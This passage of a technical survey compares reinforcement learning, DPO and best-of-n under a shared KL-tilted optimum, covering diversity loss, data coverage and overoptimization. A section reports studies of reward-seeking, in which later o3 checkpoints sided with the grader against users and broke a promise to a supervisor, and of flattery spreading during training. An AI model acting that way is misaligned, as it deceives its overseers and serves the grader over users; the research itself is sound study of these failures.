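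The path can destroy much more variety than the optimum does. Let B and C both be correct, with a reward of 1, and let A be wrong, with a reward of 0. For any β above zero, the tilted distribution keeps B five times as likely as C. Ordinary gradient steps without a penalty don't, because B's logit rises faster than C's whenever B is more common. For very small steps the equations have an exact solution. If s is the share of correct answers and m is the difference between B's and C's shares of those correct answers, then

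m³/(1 − m²)² = K × s/(1 − s),

where K is a constant set by the starting point, here 2.24. By the time 99% of answers are correct, B is 61 times as likely as C, and C has fallen from 5% of all answers to 1.6%, although the reward never favoured B. The ratio keeps growing for as long as training continues. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) calls this kind of feedback a rich-get-richer loop. In a theoretical study of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also finds that variety declines continuously without a KL penalty. A penalty preserves some of it, at a cost in training accuracy.

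The natural gradient would have kept the ratio at five to one in this example. GX-Chen and colleagues are therefore right that a perfect optimizer can produce a narrow policy, but an imperfect one can produce a narrower policy for the same reward. Dymetman adds that the policy can also narrow when the network can't represent the tilted distribution, because a small β then favours whichever reachable policy is most often correct, even if it covers only a few of the correct answers.

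*ARMOR* (2026) reports that as the penalty coefficient β increased, KL(π ‖ π_ref) shrank quickly, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) fell much more slowly. A policy can stop giving many of the reference model's answers and still keep KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual measure, low, because it averages only over answers the policy still gives.

Lost variety directly affects best-of-n. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. In one run they rewarded the fraction of tests that a program passed, and in another they rewarded only programs that passed every test.

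| Model | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@128 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| Rewarded for fraction of tests | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |
| Rewarded for passing all tests | 9.2% | 22.7% | 11.7% | 23.0% |

The model rewarded for the fraction of tests passed was better with one attempt and slightly worse with 128. Bagirov and colleagues cite earlier work by Yue and colleagues that found the same crossover in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. With many attempts, a model can do well on problems it solves only occasionally. If it solves a problem once in 50 tries on average, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training reduces its success rate to once in 1,000, that chance falls to 12%.

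The tilted distribution can't cause such a decline on the prompts it is computed for. It multiplies the probability of the highest-reward answers by exp(r/β)/Z, which is at least 1 for those answers. A correct answer is therefore at least as likely as before on every prompt, and pass@k can't fall for any k. The measured decline must come from the optimization, the limits of the network or how training generalizes to new problems. The run rewarded only for complete solutions shows this clearly, because it got worse at producing them.

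Best-of-128 may yield less from a model after this kind of training than from the original model. The shared optimum does not account for this, because it applies when the methods are alternatives that start from the same reference model. Bagirov and colleagues instead train directly for the best reward among k attempts, which raised that measure by up to 3.7 percentage points over their baselines.

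### Traits that grow during a run

Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards, if they occur in responses that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks them with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. For a tilted distribution, the equation gives the change in a trait's frequency as the covariance between the trait and the weight exp(r/β)/Z under the reference model.

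Some hitchhiking is therefore part of the optimum, but the optimization path affects how much. Suppose half of all B responses contain flattery, compared with a tenth of A and C responses. The reference model then flatters 20% of the time. After the two unpenalized steps in the earlier table, the policy flatters 35% of the time, compared with 26% for the tilted distribution with the same KL divergence. The policy flatters more because the run moved towards B before C.

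Reward-seeking is a more worrying trait. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a well-intentioned one, so the reward can't distinguish them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which, for instance, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy uses the quotation marks it was taught the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

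They applied this test to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

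The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second task, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

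These results show that the stage at which training stops affects the resulting model, including its motives as far as this test can measure them. They are weaker evidence of path dependence in the stricter sense, that two routes to the same reward lead to different models, because Højmark and colleagues followed a single route. More training also meant more reward, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The finding also did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

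Differences in training might explain why some runs produce the trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a run divides its updates equally among ten environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be reinforced by only a tenth of the updates, while guessing what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all ten environments. *Physics of RL* makes the same prediction using a toy model in which reward-seeking can become dominant if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. In another toy model, from Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects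 on rl dynamics*, the outcome also depends on the model's traits before training.

None of this work compares reinforcement learning with DPO or best-of-n. Best-of-n can't make the model more inclined to seek reward, since its weights don't change, but it can select answers written to score well with the grader if the reference model already produces them. DPO changes the weights, so training on comparisons labelled by a grader could reinforce reward seeking. Testing this would require running DPO from the early o3 checkpoint with the same grader, then giving the resulting model the same contradictory documents.

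## Off-policy data, limited models and unseen prompts

Developers often run DPO on comparisons collected for another model, and their own model would rarely write the responses being compared. The loss includes only those responses, so it does not directly constrain the probability of any other response.

### Responses that nobody compared

In the three-response example with β = 1, suppose annotators compare only A and B, and prefer B 73.1% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the odds of B against A are 0.971, which is e times their reference value. C can have any probability, provided that A and B share the rest in this ratio.

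| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Objective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C almost absent | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.001 | 0.582 | 0.328 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.582 | 0.559 |
| C dominant | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.900 | 0.582 | −0.539 |

The DPO loss is the same for all these policies, and this would still be true if C were a harmful answer. The proof that DPO has a single optimum requires chains of comparisons connecting all the responses, but here no comparison connects C to the other two.

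A reward model trained on the same comparisons learns that B's reward is 1 higher than A's, but the comparisons don't determine its score for C either. If that score lies between those of A and B, reinforcement learning gives C a probability between 3.5% and 9.0%. If it is 10 points above A's, C gets 99.9%. Reinforcement learning is therefore safer only if the reward model's scores for responses not in the comparisons stay within a reasonable range.

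Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those DPO can reach. DPO can reach every policy PPO can because, as described earlier, tilting by the best-fitting reward also minimizes the DPO loss. To show that DPO can reach others too, they give an example in which the reference model produces each of two responses half the time and never produces a third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, but PPO can't reach it, because no finite reward can give the third response a positive probability when the reference model gives it none.

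That example depends on a reference probability of exactly zero. Language models give every sequence some probability, unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. If both policies give every response some probability, any policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also the tilted distribution for its own implicit reward, and that reward fits the comparisons equally well. A flexible enough reward model could learn that reward, and PPO would then have the same optimum. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that when the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and the policy can represent the optimum, the two methods have the same set of optima whatever the data cover.

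The methods can still pick different members of that set. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncompared responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. In language models, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a preference pair, which moves probability to responses outside the data.

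### How much the data must cover

Song and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, study what coverage each method needs for a performance guarantee. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε over the reference model's responses, the shortfall in the penalized objective is at most of order C√ε, where C is the largest factor by which a policy can raise a response's probability above its reference value.

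For DPO, the constant C must hold for every policy the network could represent, a condition called global coverage. In the running example, this constant is 20 because one candidate policy always gives answer C. For a 100-token response whose tokens each have a reference probability of ½, the constant is about 10³⁰.

Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, which concerns policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, no policy can gain more than 2R in average reward over the reference model. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the KL-penalized objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero, so its KL divergence is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is 20 nats, and the tilted distribution can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. This factor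 is far below 10³⁰, but the guarantee is still weak.

Song and colleagues also show that DPO can fail even when its implicit rewards are accurate on the reference model's responses. Suppose β is 0.1 and the implicit reward is 0.01 too low for every response the reference model normally gives. Each of those responses then has only 90.5% of its target probability, and the remaining 9.5% can go to a response the reference model never gives. This makes the KL divergence infinite, so the objective is minus infinity. If the reference model gave that response with probability one in a trillion, the response would add only 2.4 nats to the KL divergence, a penalty of 0.24 in the objective. But users would still get a response that nobody evaluated almost one time in ten.

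The contrast between the methods depends on the limit on rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning would fail on the same counterexample if its reward model were unbounded. They justify the limit by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

One remedy, hybrid preference optimization, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on the current policy's own responses, which need no labels. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. Even with complete data, the extra penalty makes the optimum closer to the reference model than DPO's tilted distribution is.

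### What fresh comparisons repair

Online DPO samples new responses from the current policy, has annotators or a reward model compare them, and trains on the results. In the running example, a policy that answers C 90% of the time would soon produce many comparisons involving C, and these would determine its probability. The correction is weaker for responses that training has made too rare. If C's probability has fallen to 0.0001, a round of 1,000 pairs has only an 18% chance of including it.

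Xu and colleagues measured the effect on safety with Llama 2 7B. DPO on a fixed safety dataset gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the reference model on safe answers from the same dataset before running DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. They then generated new responses with this reference model, labelled them with a learned reward model and ran DPO on them. The rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after four, compared with 99.5% for PPO.

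The rise from 71.8% to 86.7% is the best evidence here that fresh responses help, although the source of the labels changed too. The later rounds are harder to interpret because each used the previous round's model as its reference. With exact optimization, four such rounds multiply each response's original probability by exp(4r/β), as would a single round with β/4. Part of the gain may therefore come from stronger optimization. The final model was also much less helpful than the PPO model, according to a separate reward model.

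Shi and colleagues show that the gradient of online DPO approximates that of the penalized reinforcement learning objective when the pairs are drawn in a suitable way. The approximation gets worse as rewards grow. In their experiments with rewards scaled by 0.4, 1 and 4, reinforcement learning had a clear advantage at the larger scales.

### Models that cannot represent the target

More data won't help a network that can't represent the tilted distribution. Shi and colleagues compare reinforcement learning and DPO with unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, and judge both by the penalized objective under the true reward.

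| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the tilted distribution** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Reinforcement learning at least as good | Either can be better |

They use an example with three answers to prove that the gaps can occur. Two of the answers are good and have a reward of 1, and the third is bad and has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each answer a third of the time. With β = 0.1, the tilted distribution gives the bad answer about once in 44,000 responses.

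Now suppose the policy network can change the logit of the bad answer only by the average of its changes to the two good ones, so it can't lower the bad answer relative to both. With the right reward, the best policy reinforcement learning can find under this limit gives one of the good answers almost every time. The bad answer then appears about once in 22,000 responses, and the objective is 0.890, compared with 0.959 for the tilted distribution. DPO instead fits every preference probability. Comparisons between the first good answer and the bad one pull the policy towards the first good answer, while those between the second good answer and the bad one pull equally hard the other way. The DPO optimum is therefore the reference model, which gives the bad answer a third of the time and has an objective value of 0.667.

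With a limited policy, DPO's optimum also depends on which pairs the annotators compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) expresses DPO's fit as a sum of errors in the preference probabilities, each weighted by the number of times annotators compared that pair. If they compared only the first good answer with the bad one, DPO would match that preference exactly and learn practically the same policy as reinforcement learning.

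Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO doesn't always close the gap either, though it would in this example. A perfectly uniform policy is a stationary point for both online DPO and gradient-based reinforcement learning, because neither good answer has an advantage. Once sampling noise makes one of them slightly more common, pairs containing it outnumber the others, and online DPO with pairs drawn from the current policy moves almost all the way to the reinforcement learning optimum.

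The same limitation in the reward model reverses the result. If the model has to score the bad answer midway between the two good ones, the best fit gives all three the same score. With equal scores, reinforcement learning returns the reference model, which gives the bad answer a third of the time. DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches the tilted distribution.

When both models are too limited, which method does better depends on how well each model captures the preferences. If both can express exactly the same rewards, up to a constant, reinforcement learning and DPO again have the same optimum, and online DPO can do better than either. Otherwise, each method does better in some cases, even if one model can express everything the other can and more.

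It isn't clear which case describes real systems. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to choose each token in turn. However, developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. In tests with GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues weakened the policy by freezing half its layers and the reward model by training only its last layers. Reinforcement learning performed better with the weak policy, and DPO performed better with the weak reward model, as the theory predicts.

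### Judging answers and writing them

Reinforcement learning can also do better when the reward model and the policy are about equally large. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarization, using the DPO loss in every run to rule out the loss as an explanation for the results. For online DPO, the current policy generated 25 summaries of each text, and the summaries that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. The reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as offline DPO, starting from the same model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones.

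| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Running offline DPO twice on the smaller model gave 52.2%, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. The reward model didn't add any human preference data either, since it was trained on the same comparisons.

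Swamy and colleagues attribute the gain to a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is often easier than writing a good one. If a simple rule captures what makes a summary good, a reward model can learn that rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches a larger set, including policies that fit the comparisons but aren't optimal for any simple rule. One example is the proof, described earlier, that DPO can need more data when the reward is sparse. On this account, the advantage comes from limited data rather than from limits on what the network can represent, and it would vanish with unlimited data.

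A model trained with DPO can learn to judge answers that it can't write. This contradicts a stronger version of the explanation, suggested by some researchers, that DPO's implicit reward judges answers poorly because the model must also learn to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. A one-billion-parameter model trained with the DPO loss produced no correct routes, but it told correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model.

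If correct answers have a reward 1 higher than incorrect ones and β is 0.1, the optimal policy makes correct answers at most e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as under the reference model. An answer with a reference probability of one in a billion would still appear less than once in 45,000 attempts. Even the exact optimal policy can therefore rank every pair correctly and almost never give the right answer.

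### Selecting answers or changing the weights

Davidad objected on the Alignment Forum that changing the weights breaks correlations that selection preserves, such as a tendency for persuasive answers to be true. This objection also depends on what a network can represent. Another participant illustrated it with two positively correlated normal variables, X and Y. Picking the draw with the highest X from 1,000 draws usually gives a high Y too, but changing the distribution's parameters so that X is typically just as high may not raise Y.

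A KL penalty discourages breaking the correlation between X and Y. Suppose X and Y each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Best-of-1,000 raises X by 3.24 on average and Y by 1.62. Shifting the distribution by these amounts gives a KL divergence of 5.2 nats from the original, while shifting X by 3.24 and leaving Y unchanged gives 7.0 nats. Breaking the correlation incurs a larger penalty, so the KL-regularized optimum preserves it.

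The model in Sam Marks's counterexample combines the outputs of three submodules. In a version with numbers, the first submodule's output adds to both truth and persuasiveness, the second's only to truth, and the third's only to persuasiveness. The outputs are independent and normally distributed, with means of 1, 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 each. The model gives each submodule a weight of one third, so its average truth is 0.67 and its average persuasiveness is 1. Developers want truth but can measure only persuasiveness.

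Truth and persuasiveness are correlated because both depend on the first submodule, so selecting for persuasiveness raises truth by half as much. Best-of-36 brings average persuasiveness to about 2 and average truth to 1.17. Reinforcement learning that changes only the three weights, with no KL penalty, puts all the weight on the third submodule, which again gives an average persuasiveness of 2 but a truth of 0.

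The numbers support Christiano's reply that, with a KL penalty, only a limit on the model's capacity can cause this mismatch. With β = 0.222, the tilted distribution has an average persuasiveness of 2 and an average truth of 1.17, as selection does. A network could produce this distribution without changing the weights, by raising the outputs of the first and third submodules by 1.5 each.

| Method | Average truth | Average persuasiveness |
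|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-36 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.222 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Only the weights change, β = 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Only the weights change, β = 0.222 | 0.54 | 1.46 |

The last row is the example with both a KL penalty and a capacity limit. If training can change only the three weights, which can't be negative, the best policy puts about 0.54 on the first submodule, nothing on the second and 0.46 on the third. The penalty reduces the damage, but truth still falls below its original level, whereas selection at the same persuasiveness would have raised it to 0.90.

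Christiano is right about the optimum, but the capacity limit in the example is simple, and nobody has shown that real networks can represent the tilted distribution of a complicated reward. Marks doubted that they could approximate it well. The word "only" also depends on training reaching the optimum. A run that stops early can break correlations that the optimum would preserve, as the run in the earlier example did when it moved towards B before C. Best-of-n has neither problem because it doesn't change the network, but one of its n draws has to be a good answer.

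### Prompts outside the training data

The shared optimum is defined separately for each prompt, so two policies can both match the tilted distribution on every training prompt and differ completely on a new one. Their behavior on the new prompt depends on how the network generalizes.

To generalize to a new prompt, best-of-n needs a reward model that can score answers to it, but the answers still come from the reference model. After reinforcement learning or DPO, the weight changes must also carry over to the new prompt. Reinforcement learning can also train on unlabelled prompts, since the reward model supplies the scores.

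Researchers have mostly tested the narrower question of whether DPO's implicit reward ranks new answers as accurately as an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found almost no difference on data like the training data, where the explicit model was better in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was better in over 90%. The implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average, and 7 points at most. It also did worse when they changed only the prompts, training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles.

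The difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model for two more rounds on new responses. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when the explicit reward was used to label the responses, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the implicit reward's greater dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. The implicit reward is a sum of changes in the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" need not make it prefer "Certainly" to "Never". They prove that when responses are one token long and training changes only the network's last layer, the implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better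 than chance, while an explicit reward can rank them correctly if the internal representations are good enough.

In one experiment, models were trained to prefer four sentences expressing agreement with a statement to four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. The implicit reward measures how the policy has changed, so training on agreement in one wording had made disagreement more likely relative to agreement in other wordings. A developer who used DPO to teach refusals from a few fixed phrases could run into the same problem, although real preference data are far more varied.

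Results on real data are more mixed. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat comparisons. The explicit rewards were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, but the implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. This conflicts with Lin and colleagues' result on news summaries. There is therefore strong evidence that implicit rewards depend more on wording, but only weak evidence that they handle new kinds of prompt worse. Neither paper compares how safely policies trained by reinforcement learning and DPO behave on unseen prompts.

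Poor generalization should be listed separately from approximation error and a shortage of samples among the reasons that methods with the same target can differ in safety. A network may be able to represent the tilted distribution on every prompt and still learn a different policy, because the training data does not rule that policy out. In the experiment with paraphrases, both kinds of reward fitted the training data perfectly. The problem is closer to a shortage of samples, since comparisons for every prompt and every wording would remove it, but more comparisons of the same kind would not.

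## Experiments that keep the reward fixed and change the method

The methods share a target policy, so if limited data, training dynamics and poor generalization mattered little in practice, they should produce similar policies when they use the same reference model and reward and reach the same KL divergence from the reference model. The policies should have nearly the same average reward and nearly the same side effects, such as answer length and how often they flatter users or refuse requests.

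### What would count as a test

With the reference model and reward fixed, β alone determines the tilted distribution. Tilted distributions with the same KL divergence from the reference model therefore have the same average reward and the same frequency of every kind of answer. If two trained policies have the same divergence but different average rewards, at least one of them is not a tilted distribution, and an experimenter can then match the divergence or the reward but not both.

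Best-of-n only approximates the target, so its side effects may differ somewhat even without training errors. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of these effects. For the tilted distribution, they get the covariance formula given earlier for traits that nobody rewards. For best-of-n with continuous rewards, the weight exp(r/β)/Z in that formula becomes nFⁿ⁻¹.

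The two methods can change a behaviour in opposite directions. In the three-response example, suppose half of the A responses, none of the B responses and all of the C responses agree with a user's false belief. The reference model then agrees 40% of the time. The tilted distribution with β = 1 agrees 41% of the time and best-of-3 only 31%, although both are about a quarter of a nat from the reference model. This happens because best-of-3 moves more probability from A to B, while the tilted distribution moves more to C. A moderate difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that training went wrong.

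### Overoptimization under reinforcement learning and best-of-n

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study of how far a developer can optimize a flawed reward before the results get worse, is still the best-known comparison of two methods under one reward. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and used its score as the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, once with PPO and once with best-of-n.

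Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The curves that fitted the gain in gold score were

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d),

where the constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

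Setting each curve's derivative to zero gives a best-of-n peak at d = a/(2b) and a reinforcement learning peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The best-of-n curve returns to zero gain at twice its peak d, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak d, or 7.4 times the divergence. Larger proxies had a smaller b under both methods, so the decline was less severe. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same divergence.

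Reinforcement learning with PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. Best-of-n's divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how strongly different methods have optimized. A policy can change in ways that are unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without changing the proxy or gold score.

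The methods looked much more similar at equal proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher than best-of-n's. The similarity supports Buck's claim about policies with the same reward and suggests that much of the failure comes from the reward model, which both methods shared. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not have caused the decline in gold score, which Gao and colleagues mainly attribute to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

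The main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the tilted distribution was not their target. Separate runs varied the penalty. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without one but no higher gold score, so the penalty affected the gold score as early stopping would.

The lemma on near-optimal policies implies that, among policies at the same divergence from the reference model, one with a higher proxy score is closer to the tilted distribution. The penalty therefore brought the runs closer to the shared target, but the extra proxy reward did not measurably improve the gold score. A policy that misses the target is not necessarily worse when the reward that defines the target is flawed. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

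This experiment comes close to the ideal design because it used the same reward for both methods and covered a range of KL divergences. But its outcome was a general quality score, not a measure of harm. Aouad and colleagues fitted a scaling law in 2026 that also covers both best-of-n and tilting, but its outcome is a gold reward, which is not a measure of harm either.

### The same rise and fall in DPO

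DPO has no separate reward model whose score could keep rising while quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it overoptimizes anyway. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. SLiC stops widening the gap between two responses once the gap reaches a fixed margin. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

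With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small β often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the decline and stayed closer to the reference model, as its theory predicts. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and began to overoptimize almost immediately.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula from the 2022 experiment to these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore show that DPO's results rise and fall in a similar way to those of the other two methods, but not which of the two DPO resembles more.

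For a model of a given size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate, so these statistics were of little use in predicting the decline. Penalizing long answers changed the trade-off but did not prevent the decline. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the coverage problem described earlier, in which the loss does not determine the probabilities of responses outside the data.

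The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and its reward came from different data than the reward in the 2022 experiment. It therefore doesn't hold either the reward or the KL divergence fixed across the three methods. But it does show that overoptimization can occur without an explicit reward model.

### Generalization and diversity

A fine-tuned model may differ from its starting point because of the reward it learned from or because of how training optimized that reward. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, included best-of-n to separate these causes. If best-of-n and PPO use the same reward model but only PPO produces a side effect, the reward model alone can't explain it.

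The experiments compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 and PPO with β = 0.05, all based on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. One task was summarizing Reddit posts, with news articles as the test on unfamiliar text, and the other was following instructions. GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers.

In summarizing both Reddit posts and news, best-of-16 beat PPO, which beat supervised fine-tuning. The reward model for summaries agreed with human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news, so it transferred well to news. Best-of-16 lost as much quality on news as the supervised model it sampled from, which suggests that the loss came from that model. In following instructions, however, PPO beat best-of-16 on every test set. On the hardest instructions, which contained several steps, PPO maintained its quality much better than supervised fine-tuning.

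PPO also reduced variety. When Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of the same post, those from PPO were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from supervised fine-tuning. PPO's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16's summaries of different posts were at least as varied as the supervised model's, so the reward model alone does not explain PPO's loss of variety across posts. The main results omit best-of-16 from the single-post comparison, although the shared target is defined for a single prompt.

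The methods used the same reward model within each task, but Kirk and colleagues did not match their KL divergence. Best-of-16 can be at most 1.8 nats from the distribution it samples from. It also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, so that distribution was narrower than PPO's starting point. Some of PPO's loss of variety may reflect a stronger tilt towards high reward.

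Another result is harder to explain that way. Raising the KL penalty lowered PPO's performance, as expected, but it also lowered the variety of its answers to a single prompt. A larger penalty moves the tilted distribution back towards the reference model, which had more variety, so the trained policies can't all have been close to their targets.

### Response length at n = 8

Answer length is a useful side effect to measure, because users notice it and a reward model may unintentionally give longer answers higher scores. Gui and colleagues compared methods on dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They treated an off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth and used it to relabel the data. They ran DPO and IPO with several values of β, both on the original response pairs and on the best and worst of eight responses drawn from the reference model. They also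 trained a model to imitate best-of-8 with their BoNBoN method, which combines ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses with an IPO loss on the best and worst.

Best-of-8 sampling and the model trained to imitate it achieved high win rates against the reference model, about 85% on dialogue, while barely changing the length of answers. DPO and IPO runs with comparable win rates nearly doubled the average length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect this difference, so matching the methods on that estimate would not have matched their effect on length.

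Gui and colleagues attribute the long answers to the weakness described earlier, where training can lower the probability of both responses in a pair. In these runs the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses largely prevented this.

The labels came from the same reward model, and the comparison is fair in that the win rates were roughly equal. But it does not isolate training errors. The best of eight responses always beats the worst, so DPO was trained on one-sided preferences, the problem described earlier, and its target was not the tilted distribution. The experiment also did not include a reinforcement learning run.

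### A benchmark of seventeen algorithms

Two algorithms of the same kind can differ as much as algorithms of different kinds. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, starting from 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings, including the learning rate and the weight on the KL penalty. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge model preferred responses from each algorithm's best model to those from the supervised model it was trained from.

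| Algorithm | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-n, imitated by training | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

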